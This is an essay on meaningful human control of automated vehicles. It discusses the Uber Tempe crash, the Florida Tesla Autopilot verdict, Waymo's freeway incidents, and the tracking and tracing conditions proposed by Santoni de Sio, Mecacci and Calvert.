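On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed her. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, found that the sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 115 metres away and travelling at 43 mph (69 km/h). The software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a marked crossing.

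The software did not determine that the car needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 25 metres away, and a car at that speed needs about 27 metres to stop. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph; immediate full braking would have cut that to about 12 mph. But Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever its software was driving, to avoid erratic manoeuvres, and relied on the safety driver to brake instead. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, Uber had not designed the system to alert the driver.

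Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down 166 times in the 22 minutes before the crash, for almost a third of that time. She looked up half a second before the impact. Police found that her account had been streaming a television talent show, but she told investigators that she had been checking the system's messages on the centre console and had not been using her phones. Tempe's police chief at first called the crash unavoidable, but the department later concluded that it was "entirely avoidable" and faulted Vasquez.

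The NTSB concluded in its final report, in November 2019, that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its safety drivers badly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had earlier cut its crews from two people to one. The company maintained that the second person had handled data, not safety, but some employees had warned managers that a driver alone would find it harder to stay alert through hours of monotony. The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing where she did as contributing factors.

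The local prosecutor's office stepped aside because it had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. In March 2019 a prosecutor from another county found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and nobody else faced charges. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years' probation.

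Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who wrote before the plea, think the legal process relied on too narrow an idea of control. The authorities treated Vasquez as the one in control because the car would have responded if she had braked. But Uber had chosen to test unfinished software on public roads, and Arizona had allowed such tests in order to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would hold both Uber and Arizona partly culpable, and therefore obliged to explain themselves to Herzberg's family and the public.

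This seems right, but it doesn't excuse Vasquez. She had agreed to watch the road, and looking up a few seconds earlier would probably have saved Herzberg's life. She had no control over the disabled braking, the missing alert or the empty seat beside her. She is an awkward example of a moral crumple zone because she deserved some blame, but it seems unfair that she was the only person criminally charged over the death.

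The crash fits Matthias's gap even less well. Nobody foresaw that exact series of misclassifications, but people at Uber knew that the software was unfinished and had heard that lone drivers might stop watching. Their mistakes were spread across the company, and perhaps no single one was serious enough to justify prosecution. This is the problem of many hands, and it would have arisen even with software that did not learn.

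### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone while trying to book a flight with an airline and bent down to find it with his foot still on the accelerator. He ran a stop sign at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

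Their lawyers argued that McGee's recklessness was only part of the explanation. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the two main design defects that the judge allowed the jury to consider. One was that Autopilot would switch on almost anywhere, although the instructions restricted it to divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic. The other was that it did too little to keep drivers attentive. A driver who ignored its warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until he put the car into park and back into drive. McGee had collected 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on that journey. The judge's opinion also mentioned a 2016 Tesla video that told viewers "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", which fits the description of a moral crumple zone.

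On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the compensatory damages at $129 million, according to Hoodline (2026), so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

$19.5 million of this was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

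The victims were bystanders, which mattered a great deal. In most Autopilot deaths the person killed was the driver, and Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing. Tesla would then have paid nothing for an equally defective design.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. It said that he was overriding the car's cruise control by pressing the accelerator, that he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Tesla also warned that manufacturers would hesitate to add safety features if they had to pay when reckless drivers misused them. The point about the accelerator is strong. McGee had more power than anyone else to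 prevent this death, and he used it much worse than Vasquez used hers.

The argument that no car could have stopped in time is less persuasive, because the plaintiffs' complaint was partly about what happened before the emergency. If the system had refused to work on that road, or had locked McGee out for a day after his latest strikeout, he would have been driving himself. Nobody can know for certain whether he would still have reached for the phone, and Tesla called the expert evidence on this speculative. But 23 strikeouts are a fairly clear sign that the penalty wasn't changing how he drove, and designing a better one was Tesla's job. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, this looks like a failure of active responsibility.

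The trial also showed that accountability depends on records. According to IBTimes UK's *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash*, Tesla maintained that it could not recover some of the car's data. The plaintiffs' lawyers needed a hacker's help to obtain the data, which showed that the car had detected the hazard but had not braked. In its motion, Tesla stresses that the judge rejected the allegation that the company had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith.

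Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla wants any such cap to be based on its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. A cap based on the full $129 million in compensation would be $387 million, too high to reduce the award. The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee. On 9 November,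 Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported the company's latest request to throw out the verdict. No decision had been reported by early December.

Shares of compensation have to add up to 100%, because the victims should be paid only once, but shares of blame don't. If two people each leave a gate open and a child wanders through both, neither is less careless because of the other. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) overlooks this when it objects to punishing Tesla because the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. McGee's recklessness is no defence of Tesla's design. Tesla argues more convincingly in its motion that Florida reserves punitive damages for conduct about as bad as manslaughter, and that a state appeals court had ruled them out in a similar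 Autopilot case earlier in 2025.

Whatever the court decides, the verdict has probably affected how other cases end. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement in this case, according to Electrek (2026), but in September 2026 it settled another suit over an Autopilot death, which Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) called potentially costly.

### How people divide the blame

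Psychologists have tested how people divide the blame for a crash when they know only its outline. Most people are in this position, unlike jurors, who hear weeks of evidence about a company's choices.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues presented participants with crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while two "drivers" shared control. One drove and the other could override it, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. The Tempe crash was of this second kind, since the software failed to brake and Vasquez failed to step in. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

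In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues asked whether people make allowances for how hard it is for drivers to take over at short notice. Participants judged the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer after a crash. They recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most.

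The participants read only a few lines about invented crashes and saw no victim or documents from the manufacturer. Some may also have reasoned that a driver who agrees to supervise accepts the blame, which is a reasonable view if a person can do the job. The Florida jury also assigned the driver the larger share, but it had heard about the 23 strikeouts and penalized the company heavily too. If the experiments are a fair guide to opinion outside the courtroom, a carmaker has a reason to keep a human supervisor in the driver's seat even when that person is no longer much use as a safeguard.

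## Tracking: whose reasons the car should respond to

Keeping a person in the driver's seat gives the public somebody to blame, but it doesn't guarantee that anybody controls the car. Diplomats and campaigners faced the same problem in the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the attack without making any decisions about it. The demand for meaningful human control began as a response to this problem.

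### From weapons to cars

According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The principle was that humans, rather than computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. This principle was harder to define than to support. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that states agree humans must stay responsible for such decisions, but agree on nothing further.

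Heather Roff and Richard Moyes made an early attempt to define meaningful human control. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* lists what they thought it needs: predictable and reliable technology, transparent systems, users with accurate information, a chance to intervene in time, and mechanisms for accountability. These requirements make sense for a commander about to launch a weapon, but they fit a driverless taxi less well because nobody initiates each manoeuvre and the passenger can't correct it.

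*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws its general theory of control from the philosophy of free will. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of "guidance control", the kind of control people need over their own actions to be responsible for them. Guidance control requires that the process leading to an action respond to reasons, so that in a good range of circumstances a strong reason to act differently would make a difference. The process must also be the person's own, meaning that she has taken responsibility for acting on it.

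For example, a man with severe agoraphobia sees someone collapse in the street and knows he ought to help, but can't make himself go out. His behaviour comes from his own mind, but it doesn't respond to a reason he fully accepts, so he lacks the first part. Someone who acts because she has been brainwashed lacks the second, because her behaviour responds to somebody else's reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process to include any machine the person acts through, so both requirements apply to the person and the machine together. The first becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons, however many devices and layers of software are between them and the result. The second becomes the tracing condition, which requires that someone understands the system and answers for it.

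Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick thought that you know something only if you would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. They illustrate this with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by checking for snow in the background. A husky in the snow would have fooled it. A car can go wrong in the same way. If it slows down outside a school only because there is a speed bump, it may seem to be responding to the children's safety, but it would no longer slow down if the council removed the bump.

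A car has to track both facts and reasons. It could detect children at the kerb and still fail to slow down for them, or it could be programmed to slow down for children but mistake one for a litter bin.

Tracking does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon does what she wants, so it is under meaningful human control, and she is to blame. By the same logic, a company that deliberately set its taxis to crowd cyclists off the road would be in control of the taxis. But a critic could reply that cyclists' reasons are relevant too, and that the taxis fail the tracking condition because they do not respond to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about this, because deciding whose reasons are relevant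 is a moral judgement.

### Michon's three levels of control

Traffic psychologists usually describe a driver's control with a model that John Michon published in 1985. It has three levels:

- Strategic: choosing where to go and by which route.
- Tactical: choosing manoeuvres, such as whether to overtake.
- Operational: steering, braking and accelerating.

The higher levels guide the lower ones. On a natural reading of the model, someone controls a car to the extent that it responds to her at any of these levels. A passenger in a driverless taxi keeps some strategic control because she enters the address, and the software has the rest of the control.

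In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio worked out the tracking condition for dual-mode vehicles, and they found this idea of control not demanding enough. It counts the taxi passenger as controlling the car even though she doesn't know how it will behave around the next cyclist. It also counts software as a controller in the same sense as a person, although only a person can be held accountable for a crash.

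A person can operate a car's controls without having meaningful human control over it. When a very drunk man turns the wheel, the car turns, so he causally controls it. But neither he nor the car responds properly to the strong reasons he has to stay off the road. A sober supervisor can be in a similar position if she can brake but cannot know in time that she needs to.

People can also control a car without operating it. Suppose a town council lowers the speed limit outside a school from 50 to 30 km/h, and the next morning every driverless taxi slows down there. The council has controlled the taxis' speed. Road layout can also contribute to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car unable to deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if separate lanes keep the two apart.

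Engineers generally look for a causal link between a controller and a machine. Santoni de Sio and colleagues look instead for a match between the machine's behaviour and people's reasons, one that holds when the reasons change. On this view, people who are nowhere near the car can control it, and many people can control it at once, though they will often want different things.

### The proximity scale

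Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order these reasons by how closely they bear on what the car does. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that several nested reasons can explain the same action. For example, a car steers right because its driver intends to leave the motorway. She is leaving to get home, and she wants to get home to go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Each reason explains the turn less directly than the one before. Reasons that she shares with other people or that others impose on her, such as traffic laws, are further removed than her own plans.

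Behind a slow cyclist, the scale might look like this:

| Distance from the car's behaviour | Kind of reason | Example | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Intention | Brake now | The driver |
| Further | Plan | Get home safely by seven | The driver or passenger |
| Further still | Law | Do not cross the solid line | The government |
| Furthest | Social norm | Do not intimidate people on bicycles | Society |

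The scale is continuous, and the four rows divide it only for convenience. How far an intention or plan is from the vehicle's behaviour depends mostly on time and complexity. An intention to brake comes just before the braking and has no simpler parts, whereas a plan to get home includes hundreds of turns and changes of speed. Only their order on the scale matters. If someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, it responds about 14 minutes late, but her intention to avoid a crater is still closer to its behaviour than the mission plan is.

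People often have the distant reasons without the near ones. For example, a woman taking a taxi home plans to get there but has no opinion about when to brake. In an ordinary taxi, the driver supplies the missing intentions. In a driverless one, they come largely from choices the company made earlier. The scale is useful for showing this, and a designer can use it to list who influences the car and notice who doesn't.

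Tracking doesn't show whose reasons the car should respond to. Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave that to society and think nobody should standardise the answer once and for all.

### Two rules and an ambulance

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give an example of how a designer might use the scale. Their algorithm has two rules:

1. Respond to a nearer reason only if it conflicts with no more distant one.
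2. Respond to the nearest reason that rule 1 allows.

Suppose a driver is late for a flight and tries to do 130 km/h where the limit is 100. Rule 1 excludes her intention to do 130 because it conflicts with the law, which is a more distant reason. Her plan to catch the flight doesn't conflict with the law as long as the car can carry it out legally, so the car does 100. If she then decides to change lanes, the car follows her decision under rule 2, provided the change is legal and safe. She still controls everything that the more distant reasons leave open. Tesla's European cars are less strict, since drivers can still set them to go slightly over the limit.

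Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that their algorithm puts safety and public rules ahead of individual freedom, and that other algorithms could do the reverse. One of their invented cases shows how far a car could take this priority. John is on his way home late at night when his self-driving car reaches the scene of a crash. He knows he has a duty to stop and help but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The steering wheel goes loose, the pedals stop working, and the car pulls over. A voice tells him to put on his safety vest and go and help. The car is under human control throughout, though John himself has very little of that control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not necessarily campaigning for cars like this.

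The algorithm has difficulty when two distant reasons conflict. For example, a car is on a two-lane road when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. The oncoming traffic has stopped, leaving one gap across a solid centre line. If the car pulls into the gap, the ambulance can get through.

The driver's intention to cross the line conflicts with the law on solid lines, so rule 1 excludes it. The driver also has a duty to make way for the ambulance, and what the car does depends on where that duty is on the scale. If the duty is more distant than the law, it excludes the law and the car crosses. If the law is more distant, the ambulance has to wait. If they are equally distant, both remain, and rule 2 can't choose between them because neither is nearer.

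Time and complexity don't help to place the two rules on the scale, since both may have been law for decades and a child could understand either. The ambulance should get through because a patient's life matters more than a painted line, but the scale doesn't measure importance. A designer could treat the duty to help save a life as a social norm, which is further out than any traffic law, and the car would then cross the line. But the car would also have to speed wherever drivers customarily do 15 km/h over the limit, because that custom is a social norm too. The designer could keep moving reasons along the scale until the car always did the right thing, but the scale would then record moral judgements she had already made, so it couldn't guide them.

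Some people also doubt that a car could recognise reasons, let alone conflicts between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the system includes people, roads and institutions, so the software does not have to understand the reasons it responds to. For example, California's new rules for driverless cars let local officials use geofencing, a digital boundary, to limit access to certain areas during emergencies, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports. A car that stays outside the boundary responds to the fire brigade's reasons without any concept of a fire. Geofencing wouldn't help the ambulance on the two-lane road, since no official could draw a boundary in time.

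### The 2016 Tesla crash

In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the Tesla's driver. According to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, Tesla argued that the car had performed within its limited capabilities and that the driver had not monitored it properly despite several warnings.

This driver had control if control means that the car responds to the pedals and the wheel. If he had braked in time, the car would have stopped. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio agree that the car responded to his nearest reasons, but they think this would be enough for control only in an old-fashioned car.

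They argue that he had two conflicting reasons. He intended to leave the driving to the car, which they infer from how long he had left the controls alone, and he also intended to arrive safely. Once he had stopped driving, he depended on the car to carry out the second intention, and it failed in two ways. First, it did not detect that he was in no state to take over, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he failed to respond to its warnings. Later, it did not detect the lorry. They call this a control gap, because at that point neither he nor the car was reliably acting on his intention to arrive safely.

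Closing the gap in this way requires more automation. A car that detects its driver's inattention and pulls over interferes with what he is doing at that moment, but it serves what he wants overall. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more meaningful human control if it makes the car more responsive to the relevant reasons.

The conclusion is surprising but seems right, though it depends heavily on the proviso. Better lane keeping alone might have widened the gap by making it easier for the driver to look away. Less automation would also have closed the gap, since without Autopilot he would have been driving. The better remedy depends on how reliably a car can judge attention and find a safe place to stop, which the argument about control doesn't establish.

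The Key Largo crash was similar, since the car responded to George McGee's foot on the accelerator rather than to his plan to get home.

### Waymo's cars on the freeway

A driverless taxi has no driver whose reasons it could respond to, so it is a good test of whether a car responds to other people's reasons. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo taxis drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo taxi on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back the vehicles behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the taxi to slow it down.

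On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing construction workers and equipment in the closed areas. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them. A spokesperson said the encounters with construction zones on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

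That is good news, but it doesn't show that the cars were tracking the right things. To apply Nozick's test, we ask what would have happened if the facts had been different. If a worker had been standing in the closed lane, the taxi might well have stopped for her, since Waymo's cars have a very good record with pedestrians. But the highway authority closed the lane so that her safety would not depend on whether a car stopped.

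Earlier incidents suggest how tracking can fail. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, covers six events in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo attributed the May events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

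Failing to recognise the zone is a failure to track facts, which better sensors or training data might fix. Setting the wrong priority is a failure to track reasons, which even a car with perfect vision could make. A human driver who swerved between cones to avoid a pile-up would probably be right to do so. There was also a decent reason for the car to leave its lane, but the software gave it too much weight against the reasons for the closure.

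Waymo recalled 3,871 cars. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them a more appropriate priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update. The November incidents still happened. The July report can't explain them, but they do show that a company can identify a reason, write it into the software and still have cars that don't reliably respond to it. The update also improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but this may not have helped with a traffic break.

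The cars did not always respond to passengers' reasons either. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo in May when it drove through a construction zone with police behind it. Slade told CBS News that he saw signs, lights and police in the distance, that the car sped up, and that he thought they were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). On Michon's model, Slade had some strategic control.

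The traffic break is awkward for the proximity scale. The officer's intention that the taxi should stay behind her is immediate and simple, which puts it at the near end, about where a driver's intention to brake would be. The passenger's plan to get across town is more distant. If the two conflict, under rule 1 the taxi follows the plan and goes round the officer. A designer can avoid this by treating the officer's signal as an expression of the law, which is surely correct. But then the signal takes priority because of her authority, not its distance from the car's behaviour.

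Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count regulators and companies as parts of the system, and at that level the public's reasons did have an effect. Waymo restricted its own freeway driving in April and again in May. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the state imposed a ban in November, within six days of the first incident, and will keep it until Waymo demonstrates that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. So the regulator had a good deal of control over the fleet, but the officer on Interstate 280 could control a taxi only by swerving in front of it.

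### Intentions or good reasons

The items on the proximity scale are intentions, plans, laws and norms. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that none of these is strictly a reason. He distinguishes motivating reasons, the combinations of belief and desire on which people act, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. Suppose a driver wants to overtake and believes that the oncoming lane is clear, but a van is coming. She has a motivating reason to pull out and a strong normative reason not to. A car that tracked her motivating reason would help her pull out into the van's path.

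Veluwenkamp argues that the theory's own foundations favour normative reasons. On accounts like Fischer and Ravizza's, a drug addict with an irresistible craving lacks control because she can't act on the good reasons she has to stop. She has motivating reasons, including the craving and her belief that the drug will satisfy it. If responding to those were enough, she would count as in control.

Veluwenkamp's correction is convincing. Preliminary work reported by Santoni de Sio and colleagues gives some further reason for caution about tracking what drivers seem to want, since drivers' intentions did not always match their behaviour. But the correction also raises a problem. If John ought to have stopped at the crash, the car that disabled his pedals was tracking his normative reasons. The car may have done the right thing, but it would be odd to say that John was controlling it.

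Veluwenkamp's other argument concerns responsibility. Some reasons belong to a particular person, as when I have a reason to visit my mother that you lack, because she is my mother. Classical utilitarians recognise only reasons that everyone shares, such as the fact that a visit would make somebody happy. If they are right, the passenger, the engineer and the regulator all have the same reason to want a taxi to leave a cyclist more room. We then cannot work out which of them is responsible for how the taxi drove from the fact that it responded to this reason, although defenders of the theory have used tracking partly for that purpose.

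Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Defenders could reject moral theories on which all reasons are shared, which would rule out many forms of consequentialism. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, and look for a new foundation for the theory. Or they could use tracking only to determine how the system should behave, and rely entirely on tracing to determine responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers the last option, which does seem to require giving up the least. A taxi company can be responsible for how its cars pass cyclists even if nobody proves that the reason for leaving a wide gap was the company's in particular. However, this option makes it less important whose reasons a car tracks than which reasons it tracks.

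### Whether tracking is a kind of control

The philosopher Scott Robbins examines each word in "meaningful human control" and finds that people use the phrase for quite different things. "Meaningful" can describe the human, who should be a competent adult rather than a child. It can describe the control, which is of little use without the time and information to exercise it. It can also describe what people should control, namely the things that matter in life. The human may be a designer, an operator, a government or the person affected. Robbins reads the tracking condition as requiring human-like decisions, which a machine could make without any human taking part in a particular decision.

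Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept much of this. They want to allow control without an operator, and they rely on tracing to ensure that a human being is involved somewhere. But Robbins's distinctions are still useful, because a taxi might respond perfectly to a cyclist's wish for more room even though she has no say over whether taxis use her street. Both are questions of human control, and a company could truthfully claim success on the first without addressing the second.

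A more basic doubt is that tracking describes value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, and that calling it control is misleading. A car that does what people have good reason to want behaves well, but perhaps nobody controls it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues partly accept this. They call their theory "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory" and place it between direct control by an operator, as meant in the international road traffic conventions, and the wider debate about keeping AI compatible with human goals.

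A better reply is that tracking requires the car's behaviour to change when the reasons change, not just to match them. A fleet that had always driven at 30 km/h outside the school would have complied with the town's new speed limit by luck. The fleet that slowed down because the council lowered the limit was responding to the council, and would presumably speed up again if the council reversed its decision.

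This works well for a council, a regulator or a company, which can all change what the car does by changing their decisions, but less well for the cyclist. A taxi may respond to one of her reasons by leaving her more room when she wobbles, but she controls it only in the way a guest controls a considerate host. It would be clearer to say that a car should track the reasons of everyone it affects, and that only some of those people control it.

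Suryana's (2026) dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, more modestly treats meaningful human control as a principle to guide design, not a state that a car finally reaches. It calls for ways to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons. The interviews by Suryana and colleagues about the cyclist and the double yellow lines were a step in that direction. Santoni de Sio and colleagues also treat control as a matter of degree. A taxi could then respond well to pedestrians but badly to police officers, and its engineers could start on the second problem without first agreeing on what control is.

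## Tracing: whether someone both understands the car and answers for it

A taxi company could get its cars to respond to every reason that matters and still have nobody who knew how they did it or would answer for a mistake. The tracing condition rules this out. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues define it, at least one person, and ideally more, among those who design or use the system must meet two requirements:

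1. She appreciates what the system can and cannot do.
2. She appreciates that she may be morally responsible for what it does.

The first requirement covers practical skill as well as knowledge. A driver who knows the manual by heart but can't take the wheel in time doesn't meet it. Both requirements are matters of degree. The person who meets them doesn't have to be the one whose reasons the car tracks. A council that lowers a speed limit doesn't need to know anything about the taxis' software, as long as someone at the company does.

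Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that meeting the condition depends partly on how institutions are designed. With cruise control, for example, someone has to decide which tasks the driver keeps, and also find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do them in practice.

### The maker knows and the driver answers

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, applied the condition to three crashes: the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, the death of Elaine Herzberg, and a 2018 collision in California in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car. They thought the drivers could be expected to know that they might be held responsible, but doubted that the drivers properly understood what the cars could do or how quickly they themselves could react. The manufacturers, as designers, knew their systems well enough to warn that a driver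 had to watch them, but many had used disclaimers to shield themselves from legal and moral consequences. So neither the drivers nor the designers met both requirements.

The evidence about the designers is thin. A disclaimer shows a company's legal position, but its engineers may still feel responsible for the crashes. The conclusion about the drivers relies mostly on general research showing that people monitor machines poorly, since little was known about what the two Tesla drivers had been doing. Still, the split that Calvert and colleagues describe is easy to recognise in any car that comes with a list of warnings.

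The same person needs to understand the car and answer for it, because knowledge and responsibility do little good when they are split between people. Suppose a carmaker's engineers know that their system tends to miss stationary vehicles just beyond a bend, while the driver knows only that people will blame her if it hits one. The engineers have less reason to act on what they know if someone else will take the blame, and the driver can't allow for a flaw she hasn't been told about.

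A strong sense of responsibility doesn't make up for missing knowledge. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, discuss the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Faulty sensors set off a new automatic control system that the pilots didn't know their aircraft had. As professionals, the pilots presumably took their duty to their passengers very seriously.

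A group could also meet the two requirements if its members talk to one another. A safety manager who signs off each software release doesn't have to read the code herself if she can question the engineers who wrote it and refuse to sign. A driver and an engineer who never meet are not a group in this sense, because their only link is the manual. A company can fail in the same way internally, as Uber did when its managers left safety drivers to work alone despite employees' warnings.

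Calvert and colleagues suggest that the authorities who approve vehicles might also meet the tracing condition. The Dutch authority that approved Tesla's system must know far more about its limits than most drivers, but still holds the driver responsible. Both could be responsible, the authority for the approval and the driver for the driving. But the authority would help with tracing only if it accepted responsibility for the system it approved. A driverless taxi may meet the condition more easily than a supervised car, because the company that knows the car's limits has no driver to pass the responsibility to.

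On a literal reading, a manager who sincerely believes that crashes are the driver's problem fails the second requirement, because she doesn't appreciate her own responsibility. If tracing alone determined who is responsible, as Veluwenkamp proposes, her complacency would free her of responsibility. It seems better to treat tracing as a standard that a company has to meet before it sells the car. If nobody there accepts responsibility, the company has failed to meet the standard and can't use that failure as an excuse.

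### The evaluation cascade

Simeon Calvert, a traffic engineer at Delft, has led most of the attempts to make tracing measurable. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, broke the driving system down into components of the vehicle and the driver, so that manufacturers and licensing authorities could trace the chain of control. The group's evaluation cascade goes further and gives tracing a score. It works like this:

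1. List the people who might control the car, such as the driver and the designer.
2. Score each of them from 0 to 5 on four aspects: (A) exerting operational control, (B) being involved at all, (C) understanding the system and being able to use it, and (D) understanding their moral responsibility for it.
3. For each aspect, keep only the highest score that anyone received.
4. Go through the aspects in order. If an aspect's best score is higher than the result for the aspect before it, reduce it to that result.
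5. The result for D is the final score.

If Aᵢ is person i's score for operational control, and so on for the other aspects, the results are

K_A = maxᵢ Aᵢ

K_B = min(K_A, maxᵢ Bᵢ)

K_C = min(K_B, maxᵢ Cᵢ)

K_D = min(K_C, maxᵢ Dᵢ)

Santoni de Sio and colleagues report scores out of 5 for a dual-mode vehicle. Operational control got 5, because it was easy to say what was operating the car, and involvement got 4. Understanding of how the system works in practice and understanding of moral responsibility each got only 2. The final score was therefore 2, which they take as a sign that designers still have far to go.

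The final score is the lowest of the four best scores, so the order of the aspects doesn't affect it. Because understanding of the system scored 2, the final score would still have been 2 even if someone had understood her moral responsibility perfectly. A carmaker that saw only the final score wouldn't know whether to explain the system better or to make somebody answerable for it.

### Whether the best score should count

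Santoni de Sio and colleagues use the best score for each aspect because one person who does something perfectly may be enough to guarantee control. This makes sense for steering, since a car needs only one good driver. But it doesn't work for understanding and responsibility, which the tracing condition requires in the same person. Suppose we turn the verdict on the three crashes into scores, with invented numbers:

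| Aspect | Driver | Designer | Best score | Result after the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B: involvement | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C: understanding of the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| D: understanding of responsibility | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The car scores 4 out of 5, although the driver barely understands it and the designer barely accepts any responsibility for it. Tracing was supposed to expose this split between understanding and responsibility.

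The remedy is to combine C and D for each person before looking for the best person:

maxᵢ min(Cᵢ, Dᵢ)

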